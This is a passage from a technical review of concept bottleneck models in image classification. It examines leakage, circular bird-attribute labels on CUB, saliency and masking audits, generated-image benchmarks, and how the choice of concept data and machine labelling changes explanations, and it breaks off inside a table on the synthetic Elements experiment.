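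This is a strong case against demanding that CBMs never leak, since the PartImageNet results show how much accuracy can be lost that way. It is a weaker defence of the explanations. If only the concepts reach the final classifier, they account for its predictions, including the bad ones, contrary to Espinosa Zarlenga's claim that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions when its vocabulary is incomplete. The overlap in the largest weights is also less reassuring than it looks, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones.

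The final classifier in hybrids of this kind is linear, so a developer could separately add up the contributions of the named concepts and the unlabelled activations for each image, and report both totals. A reader would then know how much of the prediction the concepts leave unexplained. This isn't possible when the extra information is part of a score labelled "wing colour".

### From possible solutions to likely ones

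The proofs above show that a lookup detector can score well on concepts and that a trained final classifier can exploit meaningless directions, but not how likely ordinary training is to produce either. On data with class-level labels, a lookup detector and a detector that finds bellies may have nearly the same training loss. Which one training produces depends on the photographs, the backbone and the training method, none of which are part of the class-lookup proof. The random-projection proof uses random directions, whereas developers fit theirs to examples of a concept.

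Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a preference for simple solutions favours leaky models, but it could also favour circular ones. For a backbone already trained to separate species, recognising the species may well be easier than finding the belly. Alshami and colleagues suspect that their bird models memorised the concept profiles of whole classes, but they base this on the models' poor performance on edited images. Experiments of that sort are needed to determine how often training produces circular models.

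## Audits of classifiers trained on bird attributes

Much of what researchers know about circular concept labels in trained models comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). It has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and is the standard benchmark for CBMs. Most papers that use it rely on concept labels that depend only on the species, so a detector can match them by recognising the species and looking up its attributes. Researchers have studied what trained detectors respond to by drawing heat maps, removing parts of birds from images and generating pictures of birds that do not exist.

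### How the attribute labels were made

The collection comes with 312 yes/no attributes in 28 groups, such as leg colour and belly pattern. Koh and colleagues describe them as concepts that birders use in their reasoning, but the people who labelled the photographs were not birding experts. For each photograph, one crowdworker on Amazon Mechanical Turk recorded which attributes the bird had and how certain they were of each answer, on a four-point scale from "not observable" to "definitely". Workers also used the words differently, so some called a belly red and others called it rufous.

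To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow got the label "black wings". They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote. They concede some exceptions, because some photographs hide a body part and some birds change appearance with sex or age. The workers had recorded which parts were visible, but Koh and colleagues used this information only when simulating corrections by a user, so a photograph of a bird facing away from the camera still served as a training example of its species' breast colour.

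Later papers adopted the same procedure. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work for the vote and adds that it improves overall performance. The drawback becomes obvious when people have to check the labels. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes a user study with two species of sparrow that kept only photographs clearly showing every relevant body region, because the labels would otherwise have included marks that participants could not see.

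Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how often the vote differs from the workers' answers. The species labels match those answers for about 82% of image-attribute pairs. The match rises to just 84% when only the answers that workers were most certain of, just over half of the total, are kept. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker recorded an attribute that the species' list lacks, which can happen when only a minority of the species' birds have a particular plumage.

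A detector that reproduced the workers' answers exactly would therefore score about 82% against the species labels, whereas many CBMs score 95% or more. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a detector can score well above 82% only if it uses cues to the species. This conclusion is too strong, because some of the disagreements between the answers and the labels are workers' mistakes, which a good detector would not repeat. But when a bird's belly is hidden in a photograph and the detector still agrees with the label for it, the detector must be using something other than the belly.

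Saralajew and colleagues also tested how well the attributes recorded for an individual photograph identify the species. The best of several classifiers given the workers' answers for all 112 attributes named the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing and over 70% for widely used CBMs. Noise in the answers lowers the 37.5%, so they treat it as a rough reference point instead of a ceiling. The gap is still large enough to question where the rest of the CBMs' accuracy comes from.

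### Early audits of where detectors look

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps, a kind of heat map, to examine CBMs for bird photographs and knee x-rays. The map for a leg-colour detector should highlight the legs, but in their bird examples the maps for attributes such as wing pattern and leg colour covered the whole bird. They also reported that jointly trained CBMs encode information about the class beyond the concepts. Their evidence about where the maps highlighted consisted of example images, so it could not show how common the problem was.

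Saralajew and colleagues summarise later, quantitative audits. Huang and colleagues (2024) checked whether the peak of each concept's map fell near the right body part, and found that most concepts in standard CBMs failed this test across eight backbones. Raman and colleagues (2025) masked either the relevant region of the bird or an irrelevant one. In two later kinds of concept model, concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 percentage points whichever region they masked.

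In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) removed the bill from a photograph and found that their model still reported a black bill, an all-purpose bill shape and a bill shorter than the head, all with high confidence. When they removed the whole head, the model still reported two of these three attributes.

Their explanation is that many attributes occur together, such as a blue forehead with a blue crown or yellow underparts with a yellow belly, so a model can learn one and use it to predict the other without recognising the species. To check this, they split the test photographs for each pair of attributes into birds with both or neither and birds with exactly one. For strongly correlated pairs, accuracy was lower on the birds with exactly one. A detector that always recognised the species would have done equally well on both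 groups, because the species determines the labels. The gap therefore suggests either that detectors rely on related attributes or that they mistake unusual species for more typical ones.

Researchers cannot control the correlation between two attributes in bird photographs, so Heidemann and colleagues generated scenes of simple 3D shapes. They varied how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat facets) appeared together. When the two always appeared together in training, the model's accuracy on new scenes where the shapes varied independently was 99.5% for the torus but only 43.1% for the icosphere, because it had learned the easier shape and used it to predict both. With the full training set, this failure appeared only at correlations of about 0.9 or higher, but with less data it appeared at lower correlations. A standard test set with the same correlation as the training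 set did not reveal it.

Giving more weight to scenes that contained only one of the two shapes raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94. The method needs some such scenes in the training set, though, and for many pairs of bird attributes, few or no images show only one of the two.

### Replacing one attribute in a generated picture

A better test would show a familiar bird with one attribute changed, but nobody can photograph a blue jay with a yellow crown. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) uses generated images instead. Its dataset of 38,400 images draws on 33 species and 32 attributes to cover 768 combinations of a species and a new attribute, with 50 images of each.

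A text-to-image model asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. Image generators of this kind, called diffusion models, start from random noise and repeatedly predict which part of it to remove. Bader and colleagues run two generations from the same starting noise, one prompted with the altered blue jay and the other with a bird on which a yellow crown is easier to draw. At each step they combine the two noise predictions, $\epsilon^{(1)}$ and $\epsilon^{(2)}$, element by element:

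$$\mu_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\epsilon^{(1)}_i + \epsilon^{(2)}_i\right) & \text{where the two differ least} \\ \epsilon^{(1)}_i & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

At first every element is averaged, so both pictures develop the same layout and crown. The share of averaged elements then shrinks to zero, so the first picture's other details can become those of a blue jay. Bader and colleagues discard the second picture.

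Bader and colleagues made 500 images per combination, used a vision-language model to reject those without the new attribute, and kept the 50 in which that model was most confident. Volunteers then checked 40 images per attribute, and the researchers dropped attributes that the volunteers confirmed in fewer than 90% of cases. In a further test, volunteers chose the attribute they saw from all the options in its group. They picked the new attribute for 94.0% of the images and avoided the old one for 96.8%.

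The benchmark scores a detector in the same two ways. $S^+$ is the percentage of images in which it reports the new attribute, and $S^-$ is the percentage in which it does not report the replaced attribute. For CBMs, $S^+$ covers the 17 new attributes that are also among the usual 112. The table gives results for several models that Bader and colleagues trained, with accuracy on ordinary CUB test photographs for comparison. A concept embedding model (CEM) is a variant of the CBM that represents each concept by a vector instead of one number and passes these vectors to the final classifier.

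| Model | Training labels | $S^+$ | $S^-$ | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent training | Species | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| CBM, joint training | Species | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| Separate network for each concept | Species | 0.4% | 100.0% | 79.4% |
| CEM | Species | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| CBM, independent training | Individual image | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
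| CBM, joint training | Individual image | 27.1% | 67.1% | 86.0% |
| People | None | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

No model reached the 50% that random guessing would achieve on the new attribute. Bader and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the models infer the concepts from the predicted class. In one example, a CBM given a blue jay with a yellow crown returned exactly the list of attributes for an ordinary blue jay.

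The sum of the two scores is more informative than comparing each with 50%, because a detector can lower $S^+$ and raise $S^-$ by predicting "no" more often. The separate networks apparently predicted "no" for almost every image, and still scored 79.4% on ordinary photographs because most birds lack most attributes. A detector that predicts "yes" at random at a fixed rate totals about 100%, whatever the rate. The two CBMs trained on species labels total 92% and 88%, so the edits did not move their predictions in the right direction overall. The CEM totals 133%, which is clearly better than random, and people total 191%.

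The sum is also evidence against the simplest version of Bader and colleagues' explanation, in which a detector always recognises the original species and looks up its attributes. Such a detector would never report the new attribute and would always report the old one, so it would score zero on both. The CBMs' scores are far from zero. They may sometimes take the altered bird for another species, or combine cues to the species with cues from related attributes. The benchmark shows that their concept scores are unreliable on these images, but not that each score comes from a lookup.

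Vision-language models, which supply the concept labels for many post-hoc CBMs, did somewhat better on the same images. Bader and colleagues tested six of them, having each model choose one attribute from each group, or none. The models picked the new attribute in 39% to 47% of cases, compared with 9.3% for guessing. They also picked the old attribute two to three times as often as guessing would.

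### Whether generated images confuse the models

Bader and colleagues compare altered birds in generated images with unaltered birds in photographs, so both the bird and the type of image change. A detector trained on photographs might fail because of something peculiar to generated images, even if it had learned the attribute properly.

Some evidence counts against this objection. Before choosing the 33 species, Bader and colleagues generated 20 pictures of each CUB species and kept only the species for which a separate classifier, trained on CUB, identified all 20 correctly. A network that learned from photographs can evidently recognize generated birds of these species. The vision-language models' results also suggest that much of the information about the new attribute survives. People's high scores are weaker evidence, because the researchers had already discarded attributes that people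 had trouble confirming.

However, the edits sometimes alter more than the intended attribute. Volunteers judged the bird still recognisable as its species in more than half of the images for 27 of the 33 species, but in more than 90% of the images for only 10. Bader and colleagues argue that resemblance to the species matters less than the presence of the new attribute. This is fair when testing whether a detector finds that attribute, but a bird that no longer resembles its species is a poor test of whether the detector relies on the species.

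A direct control would run the same detectors on generated pictures of unaltered birds. If their accuracy stayed near 96%, the substituted attribute would be the cause of the failures. Without that comparison, the exact percentages should not be read as error rates for photographs. The broader finding that detectors often do not respond to the part they are meant to detect doesn't depend on generated images, since Heidemann and colleagues found it after removing a bill from a photograph.

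### Measuring several failures in the same models

Alshami and colleagues applied the same tests to six CBMs with the same backbone, each trained from three random starts. An ordinary CBM, a CEM and the minimal CBM of Almudévar and colleagues pass soft scores or vectors to the final classifier. The other three models pass yes/no answers. Of these, the autoregressive CBM predicts concepts one after another, so each prediction depends on the earlier ones, and two versions of a stochastic CBM learn which concepts tend to vary together.

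On the SUB images, Alshami and colleagues found $S^+$ between 28% and 34% and $S^-$ between 50% and 61%, and the two scores added up to less than 100% for all six. Their CEM scored 32.6% and 52.3%, much worse than the CEM of Bader and colleagues, even though it did far better on ordinary photographs (96% against 81%). This comparison is only suggestive because the two teams trained their models differently, but the result is what one would expect if fitting the species labels more closely made a detector depend more on the species.

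#### The pointing score

To test location, Alshami and colleagues used the energy pointing game. An attribution method produces a heat map for one concept and one image. Write $a_p$ for the heat at pixel $p$, counted as zero where the map is negative, and let $m_p$ be 1 if the pixel lies on the body part that the concept refers to and 0 if it does not. The score is the share of the heat that falls on the part:

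$$\text{pointing score} = \frac{\sum_p m_p\, a_p}{\sum_p a_p}$$

The average scores on CUB depend heavily on how the map is made:

| Heat-map method | CBM | CEM | Minimal CBM | Autoregressive CBM | Stochastic CBM (amortised) | Stochastic CBM (global) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
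| Input × Gradient | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Grad-CAM computes its heatmaps from a late layer of the network, so they are coarse. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens them with pixel-level gradients, and Input × Gradient multiplies each pixel by the score's sensitivity to it. For the ordinary CBM, 28%, 65% or 22% of the same detectors' heat falls on the right part, depending on the method. The methods also rank the models differently. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.54 between the two Grad-CAM methods and −0.03 between either of them and Input × Gradient.

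These scores therefore cannot show which model uses the right part of the image most often. Their absolute level is also hard to interpret, because a map spread evenly over the whole image would score the fraction of the image that the part occupies. This may partly explain the much lower scores on Pascal-Part, which has small labelled parts. All six models scored between 0.05 and 0.10 on it with every method.

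#### Purity, leakage and hard concepts

Alshami and colleagues introduce purity, which measures whether each labelled concept corresponds to a single detector. For each label, they score how closely every detector's output agrees with it, on a scale up to 1, and subtract the second-highest score from the highest. The difference is large if the "yellow belly" label matches the "yellow belly" detector and no other. The hard models had higher purity than the soft ones on all three datasets they tested, and almost no leakage.

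On CUB, neither result is much evidence about circularity. By the argument in the previous section, a hard model's leakage must be close to zero when the class determines the labels. A detector that looked up each attribute from the species would also do well on purity, because its outputs would match the labels. Alshami and colleagues combine leakage, purity and the pointing score into an "intervention risk", which they describe as a heuristic, and the hard models are rated safer by this measure. But a lookup detector would do well on both leakage and purity, and the pointing score depends on the choice of heat map.

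Using hard concepts lowered accuracy on Pascal-Part and PartImageNet but not on CUB. On Pascal-Part, the hard models classified 52% to 70% of images correctly, compared with 80% to 83% for the soft models and 89% for an ordinary network. The loss on PartImageNet was larger. On CUB, the hard models reached 72% or 73%, the soft models 70% to 74%, and the ordinary network 73%.

Hard concepts restrict a model on Pascal-Part and PartImageNet, but barely do so on CUB. PartImageNet has too few concepts to tell its classes apart, whereas each bird species in CUB has its own attribute list, so a hard model can encode the species by outputting that list. Such a model identifies the species about twice as often as the best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the crowdworkers' answers.

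### Limiting how much of the bird a detector can see

Saralajew and colleagues avoided the uncertainty of heat maps by building detectors that process only one small square of the image at a time. Each detector scores every square and outputs the highest score, so the researchers know which square produced it. They then froze the concept scores and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from them.

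| Backbone | Concept accuracy (species labels) | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Squares of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Squares of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Squares of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel squares, the scores carry roughly as much information about the species as the crowdworkers' answers. Saralajew and colleagues infer that much of the species information in ordinary concept scores comes from outside a small patch around the attribute. They caution that changing the backbone may change more than the field of view. Very small squares may also fail simply because an attribute, such as a wing pattern, doesn't fit into one.

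Even detectors limited to small squares often relied on the wrong part of the image. Saralajew and colleagues counted a detector as correct if its best square lay close to the labelled body part. When trained on species labels, the 33-pixel detectors were correct for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes, and they mostly predicted body, wing and tail attributes from the head. A bird's head is highly distinctive of its species, which determines all the labels.

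Blurring parts of the birds led to the same conclusion. On a scale from −1 to 1, blurring the head lowered the scores of head attributes by 0.755 on average, but blurring other parts lowered the scores of their own attributes by 0.135.

### Whether the labels are at fault

Saralajew and colleagues tested how much of this comes from the majority vote by changing the labels while keeping the model's design. When they trained the same 33-pixel detectors on the workers' answers for each photograph, correct localisation of body attributes rose from 18% to 46%, while that of head attributes fell from 80% to 59%. The vote evidently causes much of the reliance on the head, but it does not cause all the failures, since these detectors were still correct for only 8% of tail attributes and 4% of leg attributes.

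*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) defends CBMs by arguing that the earlier audits tested a poor dataset. Its own dataset consists of pictures of three playing cards, where the cards are the concepts and the hand's rank in three-card poker is the class. Every labelled card is visible. In one version the cards were chosen at random, in a second they were drawn so that each rank was equally common, and in a third every hand of a given rank had the same three cards.

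Concept accuracy was above 99.9% in all three versions, but the heat maps differed. For most detectors in the first two versions, the right card received 70% to 80% of the positive heat that fell on the three cards. In the third version, most detectors did not single out the right card. For example, the two and the four of hearts appeared only in the straight flush, always together, so the model could not learn from the labels which was which. One exception was the four of clubs, which appeared with different cards in two kinds of hand.

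This is good evidence that an ordinary CBM can learn valid detectors, but the concepts have to vary separately from one another. Correct labels are not enough, because most detectors in the third version failed even though all its labels were correct.

The results on real images were less clear. Furby and colleagues trained CBMs on CheXpert, a chest x-ray dataset with labels extracted automatically from radiology reports, and compared the models' heat maps with regions that radiologists had outlined. The maps differed between concepts when the models were trained with labels for individual images, but looked alike within an image when every training x-ray with a finding had the same set of findings. No concept had more than 40% of its positive heat inside the outlined region on average, and for some, including lung opacity, the version with identical labels scored higher. They suggest that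 a detector that always responds to the same area will sometimes be right by accident.

For birds, the defence supports the design more than it supports the explanations. Better labels can record that a belly is hidden or that a female lacks the male's red crown, but they cannot provide images of blue jays with yellow crowns. Attributes help identify a species because they occur with it. On the SUB images, the two CBMs that Bader and colleagues trained on individual labels total 106% and 94%, little better than those trained on species labels. Noise in the crowdworkers' labels may be partly responsible.

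### From a failed test to the cue behind it

The heat maps, removed parts and generated images make it very likely that many bird detectors respond to cues other than the attribute they name. They are much less informative about which cue produced a particular score. Suppose a CBM reports "yellow belly" for a photograph of a goldfinch. It may have recognised the species, responded to a yellow breast, or detected the belly itself. If it fails on other goldfinches with altered bellies, it doesn't always use the belly, but any of the three could still explain the score for this photograph.

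Blurring the belly in the photograph itself gives better evidence of whether the detector uses it. If the score does not change, the detector did not need the belly, though it may have used it alongside other cues that were sufficient on their own. If the score drops, the blur itself may be the cause, so Saralajew and colleagues also blurred random areas and unrelated parts. For a CEM trained on species labels, blurring the relevant part lowered the concept score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a random blur lowered it by half as much. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The final classifier in a CEM receives vectors that contain information missing from the displayed scores, so a user who saw the "yellow belly" score barely change would not learn why the predicted species had changed.

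Researchers can locate the source of a score most precisely with the 33-pixel detectors, because they can identify the square that determined it. If a "yellow belly" score came from a square on the head, the detector did not base it on the belly. But that square might contain an eye stripe, the base of the bill and some yellow feathers, and researchers cannot tell from its position alone which of these the detector used.

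## Experiments that change the source of the concept data

Because an explanation of a classifier should describe the classifier, it should stay much the same when a researcher keeps the network fixed and replaces the images or labels behind the concepts. Any part that changes depends on the concept data as well as on the network. This test is easier to run than the bird audits because researchers don't have to work out which cue a detector uses.

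### One scene classifier explained with two collections

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the choice of concept dataset changes the explanation of a network, a question they had not seen studied before. They used a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and corn fields, and explained it once with concepts from ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with concepts from Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets label objects and their parts, and both are included in Broden, a compilation that many concept methods use.

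The simplest of the three methods fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from the objects labelled in each image, with a penalty that keeps the list of objects short. The table lists the top concepts for four scenes.

| Scene | Concepts from ADE20k | Concepts from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
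| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Some of the difference may come from the vocabulary, since an explanation can't include an ice rink if none are labelled in the collection. The pictures also differ. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k, and Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal on a bed, whereas ADE20k's show the whole room. The method finds which objects accompany a prediction in a given collection, so "corn field, because of the dog" may be an accurate summary of Pascal but is poor evidence about the network.

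The second method, NetDissect, finds the image regions where a single unit of the network is highly active and names the unit after the labelled object that overlaps them most. Of 123 units, about half received unrelated names from the two collections (the paper gives 60 in its text and 69 in its appendix). One unit was labelled a pool-table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 units passed the usual threshold for both names, so units that respond to both objects could explain few of the mismatches. That threshold is an overlap of just 4%, and the "pool table" label had an overlap of 7%, so many of these names had little support to begin with.

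For the third method, TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a concept vector from each collection for 32 common concepts. The vectors detected their concepts well within their own collections, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the 512-activation layer they used, two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. The two vectors for "pole" (0.06) and "bag" (0.01) were therefore barely more similar than random directions, though those for "ceiling" (0.27) were more alike.

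Two detectors can give every image the same score even when their vectors are nearly perpendicular. Suppose every image has two equal activations, $(t,t)$. The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular, yet both give every image the score $t$. The low similarity still makes the TCAV score unreliable, because TCAV moves the activations along the vector to places where no image lies. If the class score is $3a_1 - a_2$, its sensitivity is 3 along the first vector and −1 along the second. The same concept would then have a TCAV score of 1 or 0, depending on which of two equally accurate detectors the analyst fitted.

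Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated how much of the network's behaviour each collection could explain. They replaced the network's last layer with a new one, trained on the concept images to reproduce the original predictions from all the activations instead of a short list of concepts. The new layer matched the network on 63.7% of Pascal images and 75.7% of ADE20k images. A concept explanation uses less information, so these figures are a rough upper limit on how well it could match the network with the same images.

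Each method was run on only one network, as the paper acknowledges, so the amount of disagreement may differ for other networks. But one case is enough to show that the choice of concept data can drastically change an explanation.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than classes

The explanation "bedroom, because of the bed" suggests that the network first detects a bed and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that this is doubtful if beds are harder to learn than bedrooms. They trained a linear detector for each concept on the features of a general-purpose network and compared the detectors' scores with the scene classifier's score for each class.

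Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how easily concepts and classes are learned using normalised average precision, which is high if the images a detector ranks at the top contain the concept. The median was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For the bird dataset CUB, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. One existing method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, which all scored lower, between 9.6% and 39.9%. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

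Much of the gap is due to the measure, which treats every concept as if it were as rare as a single class so that common and rare things can be compared fairly. Suppose a detector finds 90% of yellow bellies and wrongly reports one on 10% of other birds. If a fifth of all birds have yellow bellies, 69% of its reports are correct. If only one bird in 200 had one, 4% would be. A belly colour shared by many species can help identify a bird even if its detector scores poorly on this measure. The concept detectors also had fewer examples than the scene classifier and could not adjust the features they used.

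Even so, the direction of the result supports the suspicion behind lookup detectors, that recognising a species can be easier than finding its belly.

### How well people recognise the concepts

Readers might catch a circular explanation by comparing it with the picture, but only if they can find the concepts there. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were in a photograph. The interface turned their answers into scores for four possible scenes, and the participants guessed which scene the network had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

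| Explanation | Concepts present that people found | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The researchers chose photographs for which the true concepts always led to the network's prediction, so a participant who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The errors in the concept groups therefore came from people misjudging what was in the picture. The concept groups scored about 3 to 5 percentage points higher than the group with example images, a small difference compared with the variation between participants (standard deviations of 22 to 30 points).

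Most participants (82%) preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. CBMs for birds usually have 112 concepts. The participants had little experience of machine learning, which probably affected their preferences more than their ability to recognize objects such as lamps. People who miss more than a quarter of the concepts in a list of eight will often fail to notice when a detector reports the wrong one.

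### How vision-language models supply the labels

Developers increasingly get their concept labels from vision-language models. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) introduced a widely used recipe with four steps:

1. Create a list of concepts, usually by asking a language model what each class looks like, and filter out unsuitable ones.
2. Run the training images through the classifier's backbone to get their activations, and use CLIP to measure how similar each image is to each concept phrase.
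3. Fit a linear concept layer on the activations so that its outputs follow CLIP's similarities across the training images.
4. Train a sparse final layer to predict the class from those outputs.

CLIP gives one similarity score for the whole picture, so it doesn't show where the yellow belly is supposed to be. *VLG-CBM* (2024) replaces CLIP with Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts free text. Given the phrase "yellow belly", Grounding DINO draws boxes around possible matches and gives each a confidence score. The image gets the label if any box's score exceeds a threshold. Developers can use the boxes to discard poor matches, or train the concept detector on cut-outs so that it depends less on the background. A third option is to ask a multimodal model whether the concept is present and record its answer.

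In all three cases, the concept detectors are usually trained on the same photographs as the classifier. The detectors therefore work on the kind of image the classifier was trained on, but the concept words may come from the class names. The labelling model may also recognise the class and report what normally goes with it, and Bader and colleagues found some evidence of this using altered images of birds.

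### Machine labels compared with human ones

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared machine labels with the existing labels of three datasets. They gave every method the datasets' own vocabulary, so poorly chosen concept names could not explain the differences. Precision falls when a model assigns concepts that the reference labels lack, and recall falls when it misses concepts they contain.

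| Labelling model | Shapes3D (precision / recall) | CelebA (precision / recall) | CUB (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

All three models did badly on Shapes3D, whose concepts are the colours, shapes and orientations of simple objects. Debole and colleagues suspect that its synthetic images are too unlike the photographs the models were trained on. None of the models did well on CelebA either, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as hair colour and glasses.

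Grounding DINO's near-perfect score on birds is harder to interpret. The usual CUB labels describe the species, so a model that labelled only what was visible in each photograph should often differ from them. But a procedure that searched each photograph only for the attributes listed for its species would easily match the labels closely, since it could hardly add a wrong one. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a multimodal model given reference pictures of each concept matched the CUB labels 74% of the time. The paper warns that the labels are too noisy for this to measure absolute quality.

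The cleanest test of the labels' effect compares two CBMs of the same design, one trained on human labels and the other on LLaVA's answers. On CelebA, both models predicted the celebrity's gender equally well, with an $F_1$ score of 0.95 (this score combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). But the score for concept accuracy fell from 0.75 with human labels to 0.51 with LLaVA's.

Debole and colleagues also measured leakage, using a different method from those described earlier. They ranked the concepts by how closely their true labels correlate with the class, then tried to predict the class from the least relevant concepts. If the model's concept scores predict the class better than the true labels do, the scores must contain other information about the class. The resulting leakage measure runs from 0 to 1, and on CelebA it rose from 0.41 with human labels to 0.99 with LLaVA's.

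High overall accuracy can also hide errors on the concepts that matter most. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) used automatic labels to describe defects in manufactured goods and other objects. These labels agreed with 91.3% of the labels in a hand-labelled set of 400 images. On pictures of hazelnuts, precision and recall were both 0.99 for concepts that describe a normal nut, but 0.71 and 0.72 for those that describe a defect. The automatic labels were least accurate for diffuse properties such as "uneven tone", on which experts may also disagree.

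A small number of human labels can repair much of the damage. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, used people's labels for 340 training images and spread them to the rest with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an image's concepts from those of similar labelled images. Similarity depends on the distance between the vectors $z$ and $z'$ that a pretrained vision model assigns to the two images:

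$$K(z,z') = \alpha^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

The constant $\rho$ sets how far a label's influence reaches, and $\alpha$ sets its overall strength. The table gives $F_1$ scores for the concepts. The ranges cover three CBMs with machine labels and two versions of the new method.

| Dataset | Machine labels only | 340 images with human labels | CBM with all human labels |
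|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.54–0.57 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.54–0.58 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 0.48–0.79 | 0.82–0.89 | 0.86 |

The gains on Shapes3D are good evidence that the labels were at fault, because its labels describe each image and its concepts vary freely. The other results are harder to interpret. Photographs of the same bird species will often lie close together in the vision model's space, so spreading a label to an image's neighbours may mostly spread it to other images of that species. When labels depend only on the species, this would raise the score whether or not anything detected a belly. In the skin lesion experiment, the "concepts" were seven types of lesion and the class was whether the lesion was malignant. A lesion type is almost the diagnosis itself, so this experiment gives little evidence of whether the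 method can detect signs such as irregular pigment.

### The Elements experiment

Photographs rarely come with complete and reliable concept labels, which makes it hard to tell whether an error comes from the detector or the label. Schmalwasser and colleagues avoided this problem by using Elements, a synthetic dataset from *Explaining Explainability* (2024). Its images contain objects defined by shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square, so the concepts in each image are known. After a network had learned to recognise objects in images containing several of them, the researchers froze it. The new task was to classify images of single objects into 36 classes.

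The first experiments used four sources of images to train concept vectors, all with correct labels. One source was the single-object images themselves. Two others had several objects per image, of which either all or at least one had the concept. The fourth consisted of abstract patterns, such as plain stripes, that looked nothing like the task's images. The next experiments returned to the task's own images and changed the labels, using CLIP, DINOv3 or Grounding DINO as the labelling model. As a control, 25% of the correct labels were flipped at random.

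For each set of detectors, they measured class accuracy in two ways. First, they trained a final classifier on the detectors' scores, as in an ordinary post-hoc CBM. Second, they combined the scores using a fixed rule that would be correct if the scores represented the true concepts. For example, the rule combines red, striped and square into the class "red striped square".

| Source of the concept data | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, learned classifier | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
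|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, CLIP labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, DINOv3 labels | 58% | 100% | 78% |
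| Task images, Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

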